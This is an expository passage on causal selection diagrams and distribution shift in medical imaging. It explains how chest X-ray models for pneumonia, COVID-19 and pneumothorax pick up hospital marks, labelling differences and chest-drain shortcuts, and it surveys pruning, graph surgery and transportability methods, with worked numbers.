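The probability of an opacity given pneumonia is stable. The only path from S to O runs through D, and conditioning on D blocks it:

P(o | d) = P(o | d, s)

The probability of pneumonia given an opacity is unstable, because S points straight at D. To see how much this matters, take an invented sign that appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. If a fraction p of patients have pneumonia, then:

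P(D = 1 | O = 1) = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p))

Two of the hospital systems in the study described below had pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%. At the first rate, the probability that a patient with the sign has pneumonia would be 0.2736/0.3394, or about 81%. At the second, it would be 0.0096/0.1084, or about 9%. A feature that detected this sign perfectly would respond to the same thing in both places, but most of the patients it picked out at the second would not have pneumonia.

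The only path between a site mark and pneumonia is M ← A ← S → D, which forks at S. Within one hospital, S has a single value, so the path is blocked and the mark carries no information about who has pneumonia. In data pooled from both hospitals, S varies and the path is open, so a mark from the hospital with more pneumonia predicts pneumonia. At a third hospital, the mark may be missing or may be associated with a different rate of pneumonia.

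The stability of P(o | d) depends on there being no arrow S → O. If we add that arrow, the opacity depends on the hospital even among patients with pneumonia. This is a manifestation shift, and it could happen if one hospital X-rays people earlier in their illness, when less is visible.

An arrow A → O would also invalidate the result, because it would open the path S → A → O. This arrow is unnecessary if O means a change in the lung itself, but it may be needed if O means the opacity as it appears in the image. A learned feature is computed from pixels, so its relation to the disease is stable only if pneumonia shows up the same way at both hospitals and the scanner doesn't affect the feature.

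Subbaswamy and colleagues drew a similar diagram for departments within a hospital, each with its own equipment and image style. In their version, style also affects the X-ray used for diagnosis, so conditioning on any observed feature makes the prediction unstable, as in the aspirin example.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems:

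- The National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) supplied 112,120 images, of which 1,353 (1.2%) had a pneumonia label.
- Mount Sinai Hospital supplied 42,396, of which 14,515 (34.2%) did.
- The Indiana University network supplied 3,807, of which 39 (1.0%) did.

They trained a standard image network on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both, then tested each version on new patients. The results are AUCs, another name for the AUROC:

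| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. A change in prevalence can't explain the drop, because AUC compares patients with the disease to patients without it, regardless of how many are in each group. If the model had responded only to a sign with a stable P(o | d), its AUC would have been the same at both sites. So the sites must also have differed in how they made images, how pneumonia showed in their patients, or how they assigned labels.

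Prevalence does explain most of the fall in the share of flagged patients who had a pneumonia label. When Zech and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of cases, that share was 48% at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at NIH. If the model had kept its Mount Sinai false alarm rate at NIH, the share there would still have been only about 2%.

Neither single-site model did significantly worse in Indiana than at the site where it was trained. But Indiana had only 39 cases, so the confidence intervals are about 0.16 wide, and a drop of the size seen elsewhere could easily have gone undetected.

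The model trained on both sites had the highest score in the table, 0.931 on pooled data, but within each hospital it was no better than a model trained there alone (0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai, and 0.733 against 0.750 at NIH). Its advantage on the pooled data came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals.

To see how large that advantage can be, suppose that a model ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image. Take one patient with pneumonia and one without. The model ranks them correctly if the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, ranks them wrongly in the opposite case, and ties if both come from the same hospital. Counting a tie as half, the AUC is the average of two shares, the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai and the share of other patients who come from NIH:

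AUC = ½ × (14,515/15,868 + 110,767/138,648)  
= ½ × (0.915 + 0.799)  
= 0.857

Zech and colleagues ran this trivial ranking on their test set and reported 0.861.

The same counts come close to reproducing the 0.931. Of all such pairs, about 73% match a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai with a patient without pneumonia from NIH, 18% come entirely from Mount Sinai and 7% entirely from NIH. A model that always ranked Mount Sinai above NIH, and otherwise did as well within each hospital as the jointly trained model did, would score:

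0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929

The real network may owe some of its success on pairs from different hospitals to detecting disease, since Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker. But a network that could identify the hospital wouldn't need to detect disease to succeed on those pairs.

### Recognizing the hospital

Networks can easily recognize which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the source of an image, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal tokens helped, but cropping them out would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

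Later work suggests that this is common. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a classifier that could tell four large public collections apart almost perfectly, even though they used only one X-ray view. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that, on one multi-site collection, a linear classifier using the internal representations of general-purpose medical models could identify the scanner's manufacturer (out of 15) with 86% accuracy and the institution (out of 37) with 47%.

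Data from one hospital can also have this problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later learned that the two places used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours, which they noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. In the pneumonia diagram, S could therefore stand for a department, and a model that used signs of the department in the images would score better on an ordinary test on held-out patients from the same hospital.

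### Changing only the prevalence

NIH and Mount Sinai differ in many ways, so the comparisons above don't isolate the effect of prevalence. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split between the hospitals varied. The last column below applies the calculation from the previous example to these cohorts, to show what a model could score from the hospital alone:

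| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana | AUC from hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

When the pneumonia rates are equal, S no longer affects D in the pooled data, and the path from site mark to pneumonia disappears. The pooled AUC was lowest in this case, about the same as the AUC in Indiana. As the rates moved apart in either direction, the pooled AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell.

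The rise is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict disease. The fall is less certain, because the confidence intervals in Indiana overlap. They run from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced model and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the one with the most Mount Sinai pneumonia. The significance tests compare each model's pooled score with its own Indiana score, and don't compare the models with each other in Indiana. Pooling unequal hospitals also doesn't always hurt performance. The model trained on all the data from both sites did better in Indiana than either single-site model, although those intervals overlap too.

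### When the labels differ too

The pneumonia diagram leaves out an important difference in how these hospitals' images were labelled. In Indiana, curators read the reports and assigned labels by hand. NIH used an automatic system with handwritten rules. For Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained a language-processing model on 405 hand-labelled reports, and it labelled a case positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. They believe this liberal policy could account for much of the 34.2% prevalence at Mount Sinai, as could the fact that most of the images there came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department.

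To include this annotation shift, we add a label L that depends on what the radiologist saw and on the hospital's policy:

D → O → L ← S

Nobody in the study measured D directly. Developers can estimate P(o | l), the probability of an opacity given the label, but L is a collider, and conditioning on it connects the opacity to the hospital. So P(o | l) can change even when P(o | d) is stable.

For example, suppose that among 1,000 patients, 100 have reports that diagnose pneumonia and another 150 have reports that call it possible. An opacity is visible in 80 of the first group and 75 of the second. A strict labeling policy, which counts only the diagnosed cases, gives a prevalence of 10% and a sensitivity of 80% for opacity. A liberal policy, which also counts the possible cases, gives 25% and 62% (155 of 250) for the same patients and images.

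In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) found direct evidence that NIH's pneumonia labels are a problem. They compared the labels with those other groups had given to the same images, and agreement, measured by F1 score (0 to 100%), was as low as 10%. Models for an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs worked fairly well across collections, while results for pneumonia depended heavily on whether NIH data was involved. They suggest giving predictions names such as "NIH Pneumonia" to show whose definition a model has learned.

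Cohen and colleagues conclude that chest X-ray models fail elsewhere because of the labels, not the images. For NIH pneumonia, the relabelling supports the claim about labels. But a disease that looks different in different patients could also produce uneven results across diagnoses, and the site-recognition results make it hard to rule out the images entirely as a cause.

Site marks can make inconsistent labels more harmful. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, write a classifier's prediction as a mixture over the groups a that a patient might belong to:

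p(y | x) = Σ_a p(y | x, a) p(a | x)

If the image x reveals the group, the model can learn a separate rule for each group, including that group's labelling errors; otherwise it has to use one blended rule. Jones and Glocker tested this by relabelling a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. They found no significant loss of accuracy when the groups were hard to tell apart (an AUC below 0.9), and larger losses for the mislabelled group as the groups became easier to separate. Their groups were defined by age, sex, race or skin type, but the same reasoning applies to hospitals, which networks can identify almost perfectly from the images.

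### Opposing diagrams for the same data

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) argue in *No Fair Lunch* that, in general, data cannot show whether prevalence or labelling explains the difference between two hospitals. For any training dataset, they write, one can construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well, like the age and language diagrams for New York, and a method that is right under one model can be wrong under the other.

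Their own examples concern fairness between groups of patients. Older people have more Alzheimer's disease, so a model that predicts outcomes from brain scans should use signs of age. In a skin cancer dataset, race may be correlated with disease only because some groups have less access to a dermatologist, and a model should not use that correlation in a clinic where patients don't face the same barrier. Both datasets show a group with a higher rate of disease, so distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how the data arose.

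The invented opacity sign illustrates the same problem. One hospital labels 81% of opacities as pneumonia and the other labels 9%. On a prevalence account, the labels are correct and the second hospital has much less pneumonia. On an annotation account, the first hospital has more patients with opacities and its staff are much more willing to call an opacity pneumonia. We can choose the labelling rates so that both accounts give the same numbers for every combination of hospital, opacity and label.

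On the annotation account, it would be a coincidence that the sign appears in 80% of labelled patients at both hospitals. An analyst could reasonably count that against the account, but the coincidence is possible. An analyst with data from only one hospital couldn't make the comparison.

The choice between these explanations matters if the model moves to a third hospital, where, say, 5% of patients have pneumonia. If the first two hospitals differ only in prevalence, Bayes' rule gives a patient with an opacity a 30% chance of having the disease. If labelling is responsible for the difference, the 80% and 10% in that calculation describe the labels rather than the disease, so the 30% has no clear meaning. Having the same radiologists relabel images from the first two hospitals could help distinguish the explanations, because it would remove the difference in labelling policy.

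## Can a predictor be built from only the relations that carry over?

When a diagram shows that the relation between images and disease depends on the hospital, a developer can wait for data from the new hospital and then correct the model, for example by using Bayes' rule to adjust for prevalence. Subbaswamy and colleagues call this reactive. Their proactive alternative, which suits a developer who doesn't yet know which hospitals will install the model, is to train it from the start on relations that no S node can change.

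### Keeping only the stable features

The simplest proactive method is graph pruning. The developer draws the selection diagram, looks for sets of features that d-separate the outcome from S, and trains an ordinary classifier on the most accurate of them. Suppose that hospital records contain two findings from each X-ray, a visible drain and a visible edge of the collapsed lung, and that hospitals differ only in when they insert drains:

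disease → drain, disease → lung edge, S → drain

Pruning keeps the lung edge as a feature and discards the drain. The collider then blocks the only path from S to the disease, so the probability of disease given the lung edge is the same at every hospital. Including the drain would open that path.

A developer without a diagram can look for a stable set of features by testing which ones keep the same relation to the outcome across several source hospitals. This works only if the source hospitals differ in the ways the target will, and if the mechanism behind the outcome doesn't vary.

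If a set passes the test and the diagram is right, the relation holds no matter how large the shift is. But sometimes no useful set passes. This happens when S points at the outcome, and also in the lung cancer example.

### Predicting as if someone had set the unstable variable

The graph surgery estimator, which Subbaswamy and colleagues propose, can use features that pruning has to discard. The lung cancer example had this diagram, with cancer T, chest pain C, aspirin use A and unrecorded smoking K:

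K → T, K → A, T → C, A → C, S → A

Surgery replaces the ordinary prediction P(T | C, A) with P(T | C, do(A)), where A is set to the value that the patient already has. Nobody's treatment changes. The do-operator just removes the arrows into aspirin, including the one from S, so the prediction can't depend on prescribing habits. It is also easy to compute:

P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T | do(A)) P(C | T, do(A))  
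= P(T) P(C | T, A)

Rule 3 of the do-calculus gives the first factor, because taking aspirin doesn't affect who has cancer. Rule 2 gives the second, because among patients with the same cancer status, the only connection between aspirin and chest pain is the aspirin's effect. A developer can estimate both factors from source records that don't include smoking.

To see what this does, suppose that half of all patients smoke and that cancer affects 18% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers, or 10% overall. Among patients on aspirin, 60% of those with cancer and 10% of the others have chest pain. For a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin, surgery gives:

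0.10 × 0.6 / (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.1) = 0.06/0.15 = 40%

The true rate of cancer among such patients depends on who gets aspirin:

| Smokers on aspirin | Non-smokers on aspirin | True rate of cancer | Surgery's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 51% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 80% | 25% | 40% |

At the first hospital, aspirin is a sign of smoking and therefore of cancer. An ordinary classifier trained there would learn the correct 51% and then be wrong by 26 percentage points at the third hospital. Surgery ignores this clue, so it is wrong by 11 points at the first hospital and 15 at the third. It is exactly right only where prescribing is unrelated to smoking.

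In general, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Redraw the diagram with only the recorded variables, using double-headed arrows for hidden common causes.
2. List the variables that S points at.
3. For every subset of the remaining features, check whether the source data determine the prediction that results from setting the listed variables. Repeat the check with the outcome set as well.
4. Fit each prediction that passes, and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out source data.

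Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning that any predictor it returns is stable. It is also complete, so if it fails, no stable surgery estimator exists. Every pruned predictor is a special case of a surgery estimator, and surgery succeeds on some problems where pruning finds only the empty set.

Surgery can produce a stable predictor even when S points at the outcome. It then drops P(T) and uses only P(C | T, A), which amounts to treating cancer and no cancer as equally likely before looking at the symptoms. For the invented opacity sign in the pneumonia example, this would give 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, at both hospitals. The correct figures were 81% and 9%, so the 89% can't be read as a probability of disease, but the model would still rank patients with the sign above patients without it.

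The method fails if hidden common causes make the interventional distribution impossible to compute, or if the diagram is wrong. Its search also doubles with each extra feature, so it suits a few recorded variables rather than the thousands of pixels in an X-ray.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested surgery on simulated data from the aspirin diagram. They generated ten source environments and then varied how strongly smoking influenced aspirin use. Ordinary regression was the most accurate method near the sources, but its error grew quickly far from them. Pruning and surgery kept their errors low there, and surgery did better than pruning.

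Their results on real data were less clear. They predicted hourly bike rentals from temperature, humidity and wind, holding out one season at a time in each of two years. They had to guess the diagram. Surgery had the lowest error of four methods in 3 of the 8 cases and the highest in 2. Anchor regression, which assumes that shifts are limited in size, was best or tied for best in the other five. Subbaswamy and colleagues observe that surgery tended to perform best when ordinary regression did badly, as one would expect of a stable method. But ordinary regression had its largest error (47.7) in one of the two cases where surgery had the highest error of the four methods (54.8).

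### Intervening on an image

With images, the developer has one very large input and no list of named features. Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, apply the theory to the image as a whole. They treat labelling as a causal task, in which a person looks at image X and assigns label Y. Hidden concepts, such as a bird's flippers and wings, influence both the image and the label. Environments differ in how images come about, for example in which birds appear against which backgrounds:

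X → Y, X ↔ Y, S → X

An ordinary classifier learns P(Y | X), which is unstable because the image is a collider between S and the hidden concepts. The effect of setting the image, P(Y | do(X)), is stable for the same reason that surgery's prediction is.

Unfortunately, photographs and their labels don't determine P(Y | do(X)). The hidden concepts and the image itself could each account for the association between image and label, and the data can't separate them. Mao and colleagues therefore add three assumptions:

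- **Decomposition.** An image consists of factors Z that the labeller uses, such as the shape of a waterbird, and lower-level signals W, such as patches of blue or the texture of feathers. Hidden causes may link W to the label, but they affect Z only through W.
- **Sufficient representation.** The internal representation R of a neural network keeps different values of Z distinct.
- **Selective prediction.** A second network receives R from one image together with another image x′. Its prediction matches the label that a person would give to the first image's Z combined with the second image's W.

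Under these assumptions, the effect has a formula without a do-operator:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_r P̂(r | x) Σ_x′ P̂(y | r, x′) P(x′)

In practice, the second network receives only a bag of small patches from x′, which destroys overall shapes but preserves colour and texture. At test time, the program combines the test image's representation with patches from 256 random training images and averages the predictions. For a waterbird, this average approximates the prediction for the bird's shape across a random sample of backgrounds.

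Mao and colleagues also tested a version that makes a single prediction without averaging, which helps to show where the improvement comes from. The table gives accuracy on data like the training set and on shifted data, where the waterbird figures are for the worst group:

| Method | Coloured digits, same | Coloured digits, shifted | Waterbirds, same | Waterbirds, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
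| Standard training | 99.5% | 8.3% | 97.3% | 52.0% |
| New network, one prediction | 97.4% | 38.8% | 96.8% | 71.6% |
| New network, averaged | 82.9% | 51.4% | 96.8% | 77.9% |

The gains are large, but less than a third of the gain on either dataset comes from averaging, the step that the formula adds at test time. The rest comes from the design and training of the new network. On the digits, averaging also lowered accuracy on unshifted data by 14.5 percentage points. Gains on sketches and artistic renditions of everyday objects ranged from 0.4 to 8.5 points, and a method with no causal formula did better in two of the twelve comparisons.

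The three assumptions are hard to check, and Mao and colleagues accept that the first may not hold in every setting. Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2024) raise a further problem in *Robust Domain Generalisation with Causal Invariant Bayesian Neural Networks*. A real network learns its weights from training data, which also depend on the environment. When they add the training data to the diagram, two of the four terms in their version of the formula, including the final prediction of the label, are no longer S-admissible. They note that a term can be transportable without being S-admissible.

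A medical version would face a more basic difficulty if the label is the disease itself. The task is then anticausal, so P(D | do(X)) is just P(D), the average rate of disease, which can't distinguish one patient from another. The approach makes sense for labels that a person assigns by looking at the image, but it still assumes that people label images the same way everywhere, which was not true of the hospitals Zech and colleagues studied.

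### From chosen features to learned ones

Pruning has a different problem with images. In a picture of a coloured digit, every pixel depends on both the digit's shape and its colour, so if the link between colour and label varies, pruning would discard the whole image. Converting the picture to greyscale solves this by removing the colour and keeping the shape.

A greyscale picture is a function of the original pixels, not a subset of them. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's 2024 work on "transportable representations" extends the theory to functions like this. For a representation φ(X), the question is whether P*(y | φ(x)) can be computed from source data. The simplest case is the stability condition, with the representation in place of the chosen features:

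P(y | φ(x)) = P(y | φ(x), s)

This gives developers many more candidates, because φ could be any function a network can learn. It also makes the condition harder to check. Greyscale conversion removes colour by design, but a network's internal features aren't guaranteed to exclude any particular information. An analyst has to know which variables in the diagram a feature responds to before using d-separation. Mislabelling a feature, such as calling a drain detector "pneumothorax", would put it in the wrong place in the diagram and could make an unstable predictor look stable.

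### Bounding the error when no exact answer exists

Sometimes the diagram and the source data give only an upper limit on a classifier's error in the target, rather than its exact value. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim calculate this limit by considering every causal model of the target that fits the diagram and the source data, and finding the one in which the classifier makes the most errors.

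This search is exact for a small problem. Suppose a binary input X affects a binary label Y and the two share a hidden cause. Y can depend on X in only four ways: it can always be 0, always be 1, equal X, or be the opposite of X. X can be 0 or 1, so eight probabilities describe any such model completely. Wherever the diagram has no S arrow, source and target must have the same probabilities for that mechanism. In one example, the first source shares the target's mechanism for Y and the second shares its mechanism for X. A classifier that always predicts the opposite of X is wrong about 11% of the time in one source and 6% in the other. Its highest possible error in the target is 18%.

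For images, neural networks replace the eight probabilities, and mechanisms that are the same in two settings share weights. The bound is tight if the data are unlimited and the search finds the true maximum.

The same search can train a classifier. An adversary program looks for the target in which the current classifier does worst, and a learner then retrains the classifier to do well on every target found so far. These two steps repeat until the worst error stops rising. With unlimited data, the resulting classifier has the lowest possible worst-case error.

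One of the examples shows why the best stable predictor need not use causes. A label has ten direct causes and a hidden one. A feature W reveals the hidden cause almost perfectly in the sources but becomes noise in the target. Another feature, Z, is an effect of the label, produced in the same way everywhere. The error rates were:

| Features used | First source | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
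| Ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The effect Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier that used only causes was stable, but its error rate in the target was five times that of the classifier that used Z. The training procedure selected Z without anyone specifying it.

One experiment used coloured digits whose colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. Standard training had a worst-case error of about 95%. Invariant risk minimization, which tries to learn a representation with the same relation to the label in every source, had an error of 65%. The new procedure had an error of 25%, as did a classifier trained on greyscale images. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim acknowledge that the comparison isn't like for like, because only their method had the selection diagram, which identified colour as what might change. A bound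 also isn't always useful, since a developer who learns that a model's error could be 95% knows not to trust the model but still can't tell how well it will perform.

### Reusing parts of a model

Two later papers relax the need for a full diagram. In *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim consider a label that depends on different inputs in the two settings. In the source, the label is the last digit of X₁ − X₂ plus noise, and in the target it is the last digit of X₃ − X₂ plus the same kind of noise. No subset of the inputs has the same relation to the label in both settings, so pruning doesn't help. But a model that has learned subtraction in the source can reuse it once it has the right inputs.

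In one experiment on combining such modules, the source contained simple arithmetic operations and the target label was the greatest common divisor of two numbers. With about 20 labelled target examples, the combined model performed nearly as well as a model given the correct structure. A model trained only on target data still performed worse after 1,000 examples. However, the source data don't help with an operation that the target needs but no source contains. The guarantees also assume that the variables are discrete and have no hidden common causes, so they don't apply to most medical images.

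Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, start from a hidden cause instead. Suppose that members of a panel answer moral questions, and that their values U influence both which questions they respond to and what they answer. A model that predicts the answer y to question x combines two steps:

P(y | x) = Σ_u P(u | x) P(y | x, u)

The first factor, abduction, infers what kind of person responded. The second, deduction, predicts what that person would answer. Another panel may have a different mix of people, which changes the first factor, but the second stays the same under the assumption that people with the same values answer in the same way. Source data determine the sum but not the two factors, so they only narrow the range of possible predictions for a new panel.

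The method works on the internal representation of a pretrained network and assumes that linear readouts of this representation give both factors. A representation transplant then shifts the representation along directions that change the abduction readout but not the deduction readout. Each transplant produces a possible target population, and the same contest between adversary and learner trains a classifier for the worst of these populations. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim note that the operation closely resembles distributed alignment search, which interpretability researchers use to test whether a named variable corresponds to particular directions inside a network.

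When the link between colour and label in coloured digits was reversed at test time, transplants gave 76.0% accuracy. Fourteen other methods, including invariant risk minimization, scored between 9.8% and 10.5%. This result is more impressive than the earlier one because the method had no diagram this time. But on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of objects, where no method's accuracy collapsed, transplants averaged 84.6%, slightly below the 85.5% of standard training.

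The best worst-case error is guaranteed only if source data is unlimited, optimization is perfect and five assumptions hold. One of these assumptions is that every transplanted representation corresponds to an image that could occur in the target. Testing this requires target images. If the assumption is only approximately true, the worst-case loss rises in proportion to the size of the violation.

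### Do causal predictors do better in practice?

Most of these methods have shown their largest gains on datasets that researchers built with a strong, reversible shortcut. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, instead used ordinary data from 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each covering several domains. For each task, they selected the features that influence the outcome, trained models on those features alone, and compared them with models trained on all available features.

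The models trained on all features were more accurate in every task, both in the original domain and in the new one. In the first version of the paper, Nastl and Hardt add that accuracy fell at least as much for the causal models. Specialized causal learning methods did no better than standard models trained on the same causal features. Algorithms that try to discover the causal features from data either failed to run or chose features that predicted no better. The results held when Nastl and Hardt allowed for mistakes in how they had classified the features. They conclude that people who want a model to work in a new domain might as well train the best one they can on all the features.

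*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the experiments don't test the method recommended in the theory. Several causal features had relations to the outcome that changed between domains, while some non-causal features had stable ones. A model with all the features could use the stable non-causal ones, so its better performance is unsurprising. On this view, Nastl and Hardt should have checked whether each feature was stable before including it, and their results show that the assumptions behind causal prediction failed in these datasets.

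The reply is right about the theory. In a selection diagram, causes aren't necessarily more stable than effects. If S points at the outcome, even the outcome's direct causes are unstable predictors, and an effect whose mechanism doesn't change, such as Z, can be an excellent predictor. But stable predictors are harder to choose in practice. People can follow the rule "use the causes" with general knowledge of a subject, whereas to use whatever is stable they need to know where the S arrows go, and checking stability by comparing the domains requires data from the new one.

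The kind of shift also matters. Salaudeen and colleagues argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) that a dataset is a useful test of causal methods only if its misleading correlations reverse, or become much weaker, in the new domain. Otherwise, a model that uses them can keep its advantage. All the features helped in all 16 tasks, which suggests that few of these datasets contained a reversal strong enough to matter. The drain classifier shows that medical images can contain such a reversal, although its training set was deliberately extreme.

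Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out when causal knowledge should help a developer who is using linear models and has a few labelled examples from the target. They accept that standard training often beats stable predictors on realistic benchmarks. They say this is because the available sources usually don't reveal which features are stable, and the stable ones may predict poorly in the developer's particular target.

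Their example is a model that predicts skin cancer from its causes and symptoms, for use in a population with different skin tones. One symptom's appearance depends on skin tone and is therefore unstable. The developer isn't sure whether a second symptom is stable. Using only the causes is safe, but adding the second symptom would give a better model if its mechanism hasn't changed. Data from a few labelled patients in the new population could show whether it has.

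Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of target patients needed to choose the better model is inversely proportional to the difference in the candidates' error on the target, so halving the difference doubles the number. With fewer patients, no algorithm can choose reliably, even with unlimited source data. In linear models, large changes in mechanism produce large differences in error, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large. If the two hospitals are nearly alike, a developer gains little from causal knowledge and may do better with an ordinary model.

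## Which learned features failed in medical imaging, and which held?

Unlike the coloured digits and waterbirds in the experiments above, medical images contain shortcuts that nobody planned. Since 2019, researchers have traced several of these shortcuts to their causes. Where the S arrow goes in a selection diagram depends on the cause, since hospitals or datasets may differ in how the images were collected, when doctors treat patients, how staff handle them, or who the patients are.

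### Where the images came from

In 2020, many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, often taking all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. This is an extreme version of the pneumonia diagram, with S standing for the collection and a prevalence of 100% in one and 0% in the other:

S → disease  
S → acquisition → site marks

Any mark that identifies the collection also reveals the label.

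DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combined 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 older images from the NIH. They built a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on the Valencia images.

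They checked other explanations for the loss. Simpler networks showed the same loss. The Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive images might have shown no sign of disease. But the loss remained when they counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

Heat maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the left and right markers, the image edges and arrows drawn on the images. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a generative network to make COVID-negative images look positive and vice versa. It changed how opaque the lungs were, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders. They also swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The odds the model gave for COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one, far more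 than after swaps of random patches. This is strong evidence that the markers affected the model's predictions for that pair of images, but it doesn't show how much of the model's overall accuracy depended on them.

DeGrave and colleagues expected the Valencia dataset to contain fewer shortcuts because both of its collections came from one region and a shared research team. But a network trained on it also did well on images from its own sources and poorly on images from elsewhere. The negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods. Using one region removes some differences in how images are acquired, but the collection an image came from still completely determined its label, so any remaining difference between the collections could be used to predict the label.

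Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, had the same expectation and got a similar result. Their networks distinguished COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia, using images cropped to the lungs:

| COVID-19 images | Other pneumonia images | AUC, same collections | AUC, new collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
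| Valencia | Valencia | 0.96 | 0.63 |

A model that relied on marks with no meaning in the new collections would score about 0.50. A score of 0.38 suggests that the marks were linked to the opposite diagnosis there. This could happen because each test collection, like those used for training, contained only COVID-19 cases or only other pneumonia. A test with this flaw can make a model look better or worse than it would be within one hospital.

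DeGrave and colleagues explain how a model might pass an external test by using shortcuts. Networks they trained to recognize a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam worked well on images from new hospitals, so those features held. Their relation to COVID-19 was unreliable, but if COVID-19 patients differ from the others in these respects in both datasets, a model can use the difference and still pass. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease, although they didn't measure how much came from shortcuts that carried over.

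Data like these are also hard to repair. One common remedy is to train a network to ignore which collection an image came from, but if the collection and the disease coincide perfectly, the network would have to ignore the disease too. Ben Ahmed and colleagues instead retrained their German–NIH model with 80 images from each of two new collections, with one collection for each class. The model's accuracy on those collections improved, but the heat maps couldn't show whether it had learned to recognize the disease or just the new collections.

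### Who had already been treated

The chest-drain shortcut requires one S arrow, for the hospital's policy on when to insert drains and when to take X-rays:

D → T, D → I, T → I, I → F, S → T

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a network trained on NIH images. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without. *Beyond Distribution Shift* later closely reproduced these results, using a second network to find the drains. The cases without drains matter most, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and patients with drains are already being treated.

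This diagram makes it possible to forecast accuracy at another hospital. Disease and drain together d-separate the feature from S, so patients with the same disease and drain status should get the same range of scores everywhere. Suppose that A₁ is the AUROC for cases with a drain, A₀ is the AUROC for cases without one, and q* is the share of cases with a drain at the new hospital. If drains are as common as before among patients without the disease, then:

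AUROC* = q* A₁ + (1 − q*) A₀

This is a transport formula for accuracy. A₁ and A₀ come from the source, and q* comes from the target.

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, report the numbers needed to use it. They tested several networks on X-rays of patients lying down at a Munich hospital, including 677 with a pneumothorax on one side, of whom 75% had a tube in the chest. The table shows an earlier and a final version of their own system alongside the NIH network. The last column applies the formula to a hospital where only 10% of cases have a drain:

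| Network | Cases with a drain | Cases without | All cases, as reported | Forecast with 10% drains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH network | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Munich, earlier version | 0.767 | 0.601 | 0.726 | 0.62 |
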